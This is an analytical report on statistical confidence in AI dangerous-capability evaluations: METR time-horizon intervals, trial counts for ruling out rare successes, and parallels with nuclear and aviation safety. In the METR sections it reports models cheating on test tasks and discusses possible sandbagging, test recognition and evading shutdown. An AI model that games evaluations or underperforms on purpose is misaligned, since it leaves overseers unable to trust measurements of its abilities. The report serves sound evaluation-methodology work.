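The current suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. METR typically runs a model eight times on each task, scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of a task and p is the predicted chance of success. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives each task a weight of 1/√(family size) so that large families don't dominate. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, such as 80%:

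80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a shallow curve with a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, and the suite has no tasks longer than that.

To calculate a 95% interval for a model's time horizon, METR draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. It fits a new curve to the sample and repeats this many times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons. Resampling only the attempts would make the interval far too narrow, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third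 of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third.

This method doesn't use a coverage factor or assume a normal distribution. The interval can also extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other, unlike an interval of plus or minus k × u.

### The upper arm

A horizon can't be negative and tends to grow multiplicatively, so it makes sense to compare the two arms of an interval on a logarithmic scale. The lower arm is the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the lower limit, and the upper arm is the logarithm of the ratio of the upper limit to the estimate. The last column below, which is not from METR, divides the upper arm by the lower one.

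| Model | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Factor down | Factor up | Upper arm ÷ lower arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Older suite* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 | 1.25–5.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.8–20.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| *Current suite* | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
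| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The two rows for the older suite and the row for GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR's own reports. The others come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026. METR reported the Mythos result only as "at least 16 hours". Using 16 as the estimate would make the ratio about 2 instead of 1.6. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave an upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6, slightly above the current figure.

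For every model in the table, the upper arm of the interval is at least as long as the lower arm. The skew is mild for horizons of five or six hours and large for the three longest horizons. METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes to find where a curve crosses 50%, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

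If three of the 80 families supplied nearly all the long tasks that a model fails, about 5% of the resamples would contain none of the three. The curves fitted to those resamples would cross 50% only at very long task lengths, if at all. The upper limit depends on the top 2.5% of resamples, so these curves alone would determine it.

The Opus 4.5 results provide some evidence for this explanation. In its January update, METR (2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's horizon hardly differs between the two rows of the table, but its upper limit fell from 20.4 hours to 10.4. METR also corrected its fitting method in March, which accounts for some of the difference. Most of the old upper arm therefore reflected a shortage of long tasks and was little evidence of what Opus 4.5 could do.

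Mythos has a longer horizon than Opus 4.6 but a shorter upper arm, so the length of the horizon is not the only cause of long upper arms. Mythos's upper arm is probably shorter because its success rate falls more steeply with task length, and a steep curve crosses 50% at a better-defined point. The model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours implies a β of about 0.8.

A single coverage factor k, applied symmetrically, does not reproduce METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Dividing half the interval's width on the logarithmic scale by 1.96 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.62. With k = 1.96, the resulting interval runs from 3.5 to 41 hours, while METR's runs from 5.3 to 60.6. Matching METR's upper limit takes k = 2.6, and matching its lower limit takes k = 1.3. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, k = 1.96 reproduces both limits because they are equally far from the estimate on the logarithmic scale. The usual factor therefore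 works for a model in the middle of the test's range, but it understates the upper limit by a third for a model near the top, which a developer is more likely to be worried about.

The logarithmic scale is a modelling choice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to proportional elsewhere. Every interval in the table lies above 30 minutes, so equal factors there should mean roughly equal steps in difficulty, but an evaluator comparing older, weaker models could not assume this.

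### Where the test runs out

METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. The older suite had a lower ceiling, which METR estimated by constructing a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven tasks that seemed faulty. METR thought no real agent could come close to this with one attempt per task. The 20.4-hour upper limit for Opus 4.5 was therefore higher than the older suite could have measured directly.

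Before choosing any coverage factor, a developer needs to check whether the longest task reaches the threshold. If the threshold is at 40 hours and the longest task takes 30 hours, no result can show directly that a model is below the threshold. The evaluator would have to extrapolate the logistic curve, whose slope, β, is estimated mostly from shorter tasks.

The published intervals also stop at the 97.5th percentile. If a false clearance is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule requires the 99.9th. METR could read that percentile off its resamples, but the resamples that determine it would be the ones with the least information about long tasks. The upper limit can become extreme when such data are scarce. When METR discarded the attempts in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, several informative long tasks had no data left, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.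 The upper limit, more than five years of full-time work, is not a credible forecast of what the model could do.

METR has been adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the latest update in November 2026, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". But as Cotra points out, longer tasks are more likely to have human times that were guessed instead of measured.

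### The errors that METR has sized

In March 2026 METR published a table of its main sources of error, with a rough size for each. These are the effects on the 50% horizon:

| Source of error | Size and direction | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | Other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35% | No |
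| Public tasks | Leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6 by 40%, and usually changes other models by 5–10% | Only as part of task selection |
| Noise in task lengths | Correcting for it might lower the strongest models by about 30% (anywhere from 0 to 60%) | No |
| More complex models of difficulty | Unclear, but probably not enough to leave the interval | No |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source, and the interval already covers it. The next three sources all suggest that the published horizons of the strongest models are too high.

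A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model manages 90%, the likelihood of the fit drops sharply, and flattening the whole curve is the best way to raise it. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the other end, this moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. METR also tried about ten other curves and tested how well each predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and it puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours.

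About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Nearly all of the model's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

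The third error is in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of 4. With data this noisy, the longest time estimates are likely to be too high. To correct for this, METR added noise to the data, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, but this figure is very uncertain.

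METR finds that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the published interval. That is true of each change alone, but combined changes can move the estimate outside it. With private tasks only and the noise correction, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 20 minutes, right at the lower limit. With those same changes, two of the other curves give 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes, just outside the interval.

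These errors overstate a model's 50% horizon, so they err on the safe side for a threshold set there, but they understate its 80% horizon. Other curves raise the 80% estimate by up to 100%, and correcting for noise would perhaps add another 20%. METR expects a model to need considerable reliability to evade shutdown in the real world, so a developer might prefer to set the threshold on the 80% horizon. Relying on the published estimate would then make the developer more likely to wrongly clear a model.

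Another of METR's choices may make the published 50% horizon too low instead. METR averages only the successful human attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) also counted failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by only 14%, but that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is as much as the distance from the estimate to one end of most intervals in the table. The net direction of the errors that the intervals leave out is therefore less certain than METR's table suggests.

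METR has already found one systematic effect. Until March 2026, its fitting program included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6's falling from about 14.5 hours to 12. The error was well within the intervals, but resampling could not have revealed it because METR fitted every resample with the same penalty.

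### What resampling cannot see

Cheating has become the largest problem of this kind. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a bug in the test or finding the hidden answer. METR marks such attempts as failures, which assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR confirmed 14 cheating attempts in 385 runs, and marking them as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Seven months later, METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating scored as failure, 71 hours with those attempts discarded, and over 270 hours with cheating scored as success. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, while the 95% interval around the lowest spans only a factor of 8. METR considered none of the figures robust, and relied on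 other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

Evaluators may also fail to bring out a model's full ability, an error that can only make the model look weaker than it is. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's Codex software in place of its usual scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The measured time horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. An evaluator who had tried only Codex would have reported a tight interval around a figure that was far too low. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this.

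The same goes for deliberate underperformance. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise a METR task. It searched 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no signs of the model holding back, but acknowledged that it had no great way to rule this out. An automated monitor used for part of the search had caught 79% of artificial examples. Models have since become better at recognising tests. A November 2026 study described in METR's *Notes* covered 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves well, and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model would need this ability to underperform only on capability tests, though the study doesn't show that any model does so.

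The gap between tests and real work usually has the opposite effect. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, which suits current training methods, but real work is messier. METR found that experienced open-source programmers gained little or nothing from AI in early 2025, when models already had horizons of about an hour. Horizons also differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

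METR treats its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. This seems reasonable for the dangers METR studies, but it rests on experience with earlier models. The size of the gap between benchmark results and real-world ability is also too uncertain to include in u with any confidence, and a developer who subtracts the gap from the score could easily remove more than the whole guard band.

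### A projection and what came after

In November 2025 METR used its intervals to forecast the time horizons of future OpenAI models. It resampled its data to get many paired estimates of the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected each pair forward, starting 60 days before the measurement because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally by then. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most ways of doing the calculation would give a result below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either of the two dangers it was assessing. It therefore judged the risk from six more months of development to be very low, provided the trend did not break.

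The OpenAI models that METR measured in that period were well below the projection. GPT-5.2, from December, had a horizon of 5.9 hours, and GPT-5.4, from March, had a horizon of 5.7 hours. These figures are not quite comparable with the projection, because METR had changed the suite in January. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, so the older suite would probably have given lower figures. The March correction to the fit lowered horizons, but by no more than 20%. Neither change is large enough to bring GPT-5.4 near 13 hours.

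GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder test of the projection. METR published its evaluation on 26 June, so under the same 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had a similar model internally in late April. The model's estimated horizon is under the projected limit only if cheating counts as failure, which gives 11.3 hours with an interval extending to 40 hours. The projection probably held, but METR's data aren't enough to confirm it. Even a confirmed success would be weak evidence, because a limit that fails 20% of the time would still pass a single check four times out of five.

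In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached a point estimate of about 17.4 hours, which is below 20 hours but above the projection's 97.5th percentile of 13 hours 25 minutes. The projection used OpenAI's growth rate and concerned OpenAI's models, so this result does not refute it. But as a limit on AI in general, 13 hours 25 minutes would have been wrong within five months. Progress also surprised people who follow the measure closely. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

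The condition about the trend may matter more than the percentile. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be accelerating progress there by a factor of two. On METR's current fit, horizons double about every 129 days, or grow by a factor of 2.7 in six months. At twice that speed, they would grow by a factor of 7. The additional factor of 2.7 is larger than the upper arm of most intervals in the table, and resampling past results would not have accounted for it.

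## How many trials does a high confidence level take?

A time horizon can take any value on a scale, but many capability thresholds are instead defined by a success rate, such as completing a dangerous task more than once in a hundred tries. Each trial ends in success or failure, and the most reassuring result is no successes. A coverage factor doesn't work for that result, because the usual standard uncertainty of a success rate s from n trials is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero when s is zero. The margin is then zero for any k, even if the evaluator ran only three trials.

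### No successes

The evaluator can instead calculate how surprising a clean result would be if the model were dangerous. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence level C, a model exactly at the threshold rate should have at most a 1 − C chance of failing every trial:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials, rounded up:

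n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as many trials, whereas ruling out a success rate ten times as low takes ten times as many. High confidence was much harder to get in the uplift trial, where it depended on the unknown tails of the error distribution. Here the number of successes follows the binomial distribution exactly if the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Most of the doubt is therefore about whether the trials meet those conditions and whether they resemble what an attacker would do.

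A strict test also causes more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and a 50% chance in 688.

The 95% is a frequentist confidence level, not the probability that the model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 299 clean trials, there is still an 18% chance that the rate is 1%, because a clean run is only 4.5 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead derives the number of trials from how bad each of the two errors is. If a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the same developer needs 915 clean trials.

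### Some successes

If the model succeeds s times in n trials, the exact upper bound p_U is the rate at which s or fewer successes would have a probability of only 1 − C:

Σ (from i = 0 to s) of [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] × p_Uⁱ × (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − C

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. With no successes, it reduces to p_U = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n), the form that *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives.

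GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs of the simulated network attack. The exact 95% upper bound on its success rate is 51%, while the normal approximation gives 41%. Even for a model that failed all ten runs, the exact upper bound would be 26%.

A developer can reduce false alarms by running more trials and tolerating a few successes. These are the trials needed to rule out a 1% rate, with the chance that a model whose true rate is 0.1% would pass:

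| Successes allowed | Trials at 95% | 0.1% model passes | Trials at 99.9% | 0.1% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 688 | 50% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 920 | 77% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 1,119 | 90% |

The developer has to choose a row before testing. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one success, and extends the test to 473 trials, hoping to see no more. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% can then pass at either 299 or 473 trials, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

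### Stopping early

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided test, in which the evaluator has to show from the number of trials and successes that the success rate is below a stated threshold. The paper derives exact tests and a sequential version that lets the evaluator check the result after every trial. When the capability is absent, the sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

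It uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the Second World War. With a threshold of 1%, it could work like this:

1. Choose a rate that would clearly be safe, such as 0.1%, and start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each trial, multiply the ratio by how much likelier the outcome is at 0.1% than at 1%. A failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a success multiplies it by 0.1.
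3. Clear the model if the ratio reaches 20, and treat it as over the threshold if the ratio falls to 1/20. Otherwise, run another trial.

A model with a 1% success rate then has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a model with a 0.1% success rate has at most a 5% chance of failing. (*Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) explains Wald's limits, which would be 19 and 1/19 here. Rounding these to 20 and 1/20 makes the guarantee strict.) A model that never succeeds passes after 332 trials, slightly more than the 299 in the fixed test, and each success adds about 255 trials. A model with a 0.1% success rate takes about 420 trials on average, compared with 628 for the smallest fixed test that is at least as reliable in both directions. For 99.9% confidence, the upper limit is 1,000, which takes 764 failures in a row to reach.

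An ordinary p-value doesn't allow this kind of monitoring. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking one is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if there is nothing to find. Shim notes that stopping early also biases estimates of effect size, so a developer shouldn't use the success rate from a sequential test to project a trend.

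Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results, often with only 10 to 50 cases. Their method sometimes allows a rigorous conclusion after about 20. However, passing such an audit shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failure. It is evidence about the model in general only if the strategy would have found any failure that existed.

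### Several capabilities and published results

A developer that tests five capabilities at 95% confidence has up to a 23% chance of at least one false clearance, if the tests are independent and the model is at the threshold on all five. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of capabilities, so each of the five needs 99% confidence. That takes 459 clean trials per capability instead of 299, and twenty capabilities would need only 597 each. The Simes correction is less strict because it sorts the p-values and applies the Bonferroni standard only to the smallest.

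Whether a correction is necessary depends on how the developer uses the test results. If the developer removes a separate safeguard after each clearance, every false clearance matters and the developer should make the correction. If the developer removes safeguards only when the model passes all five tests, a model that is over any one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing them all, even without a correction.

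Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur found a similar shortage of trials in eight public test suites, most of which measure harmful answers. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time would complete it with no failures 59% of the time. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299, and seven of the suites have at least that many. A clean result on them can therefore be good evidence against common failures, but it is weak evidence against rare ones.

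### Related tasks count for less

Test writers often produce many versions of the same task, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which is the true variance of a result divided by the variance it would have if all the trials were independent. For groups of m trials with a correlation of ρ within each group, it is

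1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten versions of each task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 trials provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Interval widths grow with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes intervals about 22.5% wider.

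Kaur warns that the formula is only a rough guide for binomial bounds, and recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the success rate vary between groups. For 30 groups of ten trials, with a correlation of 0.1 and an average success rate of 1%, this distribution gives a 12% chance of no successes, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. Ignoring the correlation would therefore more than double the risk of a false clearance. To get back to 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 43 groups, or 430 trials, which is fewer than the design effect suggests.

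The correlation is sometimes much higher. Kaur discusses a test in which Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and one of the four prompts drew a harmful response about half the time. The published figures give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. They aren't enough to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

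### Error bars on small tests

In 2024, a common recommendation was to report the normal-approximation standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended it for evaluations with many questions, with a correction when several questions share a source. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions.

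*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that this method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), fails on small tests. In simulated tests with 100 questions and known true success rates, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Some intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and intervals shrank to zero width when a model got every question right or every question wrong. Miller's correction for related questions did not fix the problem on small tests.

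Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, and consider the exact method too cautious. That is reasonable for comparing ordinary models, because both are accurate on average across all possible success rates. But a danger threshold requires accuracy at one particular rate. After 268 clean trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is already below 1%, yet a model with a 1% success rate has a 6.8% chance of producing that result. The exact bound never exceeds its stated risk, which seems worth 31 more trials. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely would need 298 trials, one fewer than the exact method. But that starting assumption is far from neutral, because it implies a 99% chance that the rate is above 1%.

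### The nuclear industry's 59 runs

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they simulate accidents. If a reactor loses its coolant, US rules require that the metal cladding around the fuel stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to accept realistic simulations if they showed a "high probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) set this probability at 95%, primarily for consistency with standard engineering practice. For normally distributed errors, the guide also accepted a margin of two standard deviations, rather than the 1.645 that 95% requires, to cover uncertainty about the shape of the distribution.

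The guide did not require a confidence level to account for the limited number of simulations. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), of Spain's nuclear regulator, writes in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* that regulators began to require one explicitly after the German company GRS popularised a method by the statistician Samuel Wilks. The standard requirement became "95/95", meaning 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases are within the limit.

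Wilks's method is the no-success formula with a rate of 5%. The analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the simulation 59 times and takes the highest temperature. The chance that all 59 results are below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the highest result is at or above that percentile with at least 95% confidence. The analyst doesn't need to assume anything about the shape of the distribution. An analyst can also use the second-highest of 93 runs or the third-highest of 124. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists 299 runs for covering 99% of cases at 95% confidence, which is also the number needed to rule out a 1% success rate.

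The result varies a lot between sets of runs. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that for a normal distribution the limit from 59 runs was 41% further from the mean than the true 95th percentile. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that repeating the analysis can give considerably different maxima, and proposes a test that would allow violations in only 1% of possible states. An operator could also cheat by making three sets of runs and reporting the lowest maximum, which would raise the chance of understating the 95th percentile from 5% to 14%. An AI developer could do the same by repeating an evaluation until the model passed.

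The 5% chance of exceeding the limit applies only after a serious nuclear reactor accident has begun, so the overall risk is much lower. Analysts also have to assume the worst size and location for the pipe break, plus the most damaging single failure in the safety systems. If such an accident happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, a 5% chance of overheating would mean one case in 200,000 reactor-years, before accounting for the pessimistic assumptions. The limit also leaves a margin before serious damage, and a containment building surrounds the reactor.

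AI evaluators can copy some of this. Mendizábal Sanz says that the default hypothesis should be that the criterion is not met, so the operator has to prove otherwise. Evaluators should likewise assume that a model has a dangerous capability until the developer shows that it doesn't. They can also make pessimistic assumptions, for example by removing a model's safeguards before an uplift trial. But a reactor keeps its containment building whatever the simulation shows, whereas a developer that clears a model may leave out the stricter safeguards that would limit the damage from a mistake. Adopting 95/95 without the other protections would therefore be much less cautious than the nuclear practice.

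The two fields also differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable. The nuclear regulator sets acceptance criteria that the operator has to meet. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that in AI, companies and safety organisations have taken over these decisions, which belong to democratic institutions.

### One failure in a billion hours

Commercial aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is much stricter. Testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to show at 95% confidence that a system meets it. With 1,000 aircraft flying continuously, it would take about 342 years.

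In 1993, Butler and Finelli and, independently, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini used a simple Bayesian example to show that if someone starts with no useful prior knowledge and a system runs for some time without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. Similarly, an evaluator who initially considers every success rate equally likely, and then sees 299 trials of an AI model without a success, should expect about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 299.

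Butler and Finelli also considered running several independently written programs side by side, so that the others could still work if one failed. This helps only if the programs rarely fail together, and showing that they rarely do would again take an impractical amount of testing. AI developers would have the same difficulty if they multiplied the failure rates of several safeguards, since one prompt might defeat them all.

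Automated AI tests are much cheaper than flight hours, so thousands of trials are often feasible. Trials with human participants are expensive, and 299 independent ones would be a very large study. Even with unlimited automated trials, the prompts might not resemble real use. Kaur found that the prompts in two safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmark prompts differ from real attacks. Still, a clean result on one kind of prompt doesn't limit the possible success rate on another kind unless there is a reason to think the two rates are related.

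Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time and an attacker can recognise a success, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 58,400 trials with no successes, or 59 such campaigns of 1,000 attempts each. A threshold stated as a rate per attempt is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts an attacker could make.

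A more promising approach is to make each trial more informative. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence that a rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Three failed campaigns multiply the odds by 729, if they are independent. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the tester chooses each prompt in response to earlier answers.

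The 90% figure is hypothetical, and a developer would have to measure it on a reference model known to have the capability. If the new model recognised the test and held back, the figure would overstate how much a failed campaign proves. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

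## What do AI developers' safety frameworks do about uncertainty at a threshold?

Developers set out their capability thresholds and the corresponding safeguards in public documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and say these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. According to Anthropic, these laws have started to require developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A duty to publish a framework does not in itself specify how sure a developer must be before clearing a model, so that depends largely on what developers write in their frameworks.

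### Words in place of a confidence level

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes many numbers but no confidence levels. AI models reach one threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if they help to double the pace of AI progress. The policy does not specify how probable either condition must be before Anthropic acts. Its standard for safety claims is a "strong argument". For example, a developer whose models could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons should make a strong argument that small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe.

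The wording implies different standards at different thresholds. The sabotage threshold covers AI systems that could "plausibly" commit sabotage, such as by tampering with the training of their successors. The threshold for new kinds of biological weapons covers systems that "can" stand in for scarce experts. Under the cost rule, "plausible" suggests acting at a low probability, perhaps 5% or 10%, while "can" suggests waiting until someone has demonstrated the ability. Two careful people who both put the probability at 10% could still disagree about whether that counts as plausible.

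Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

The 2023 version of the policy came closer to a guard band, since it required a 6× buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the figure and asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, with informal estimates of how much capability further progress would add. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. That is a good reason to doubt the 6× figure but a weaker one for not naming any figure, because a developer applies some margin whenever it clears a model, and outsiders can only criticise a margin they know about.

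### Middle zones, early warnings and precaution

Anthropic uses rule-out tests and rule-in tests. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model lacks an ability, while a high score only means that the test can't rule the ability out. A rule-in test is harder, and a high score on it is evidence that the model has the ability. The two long virology tasks serve as both kinds of test, with a rule-out bar at 50% and a rule-in bar at 80%, and Sonnet 4 scored between the two bars on both tasks.

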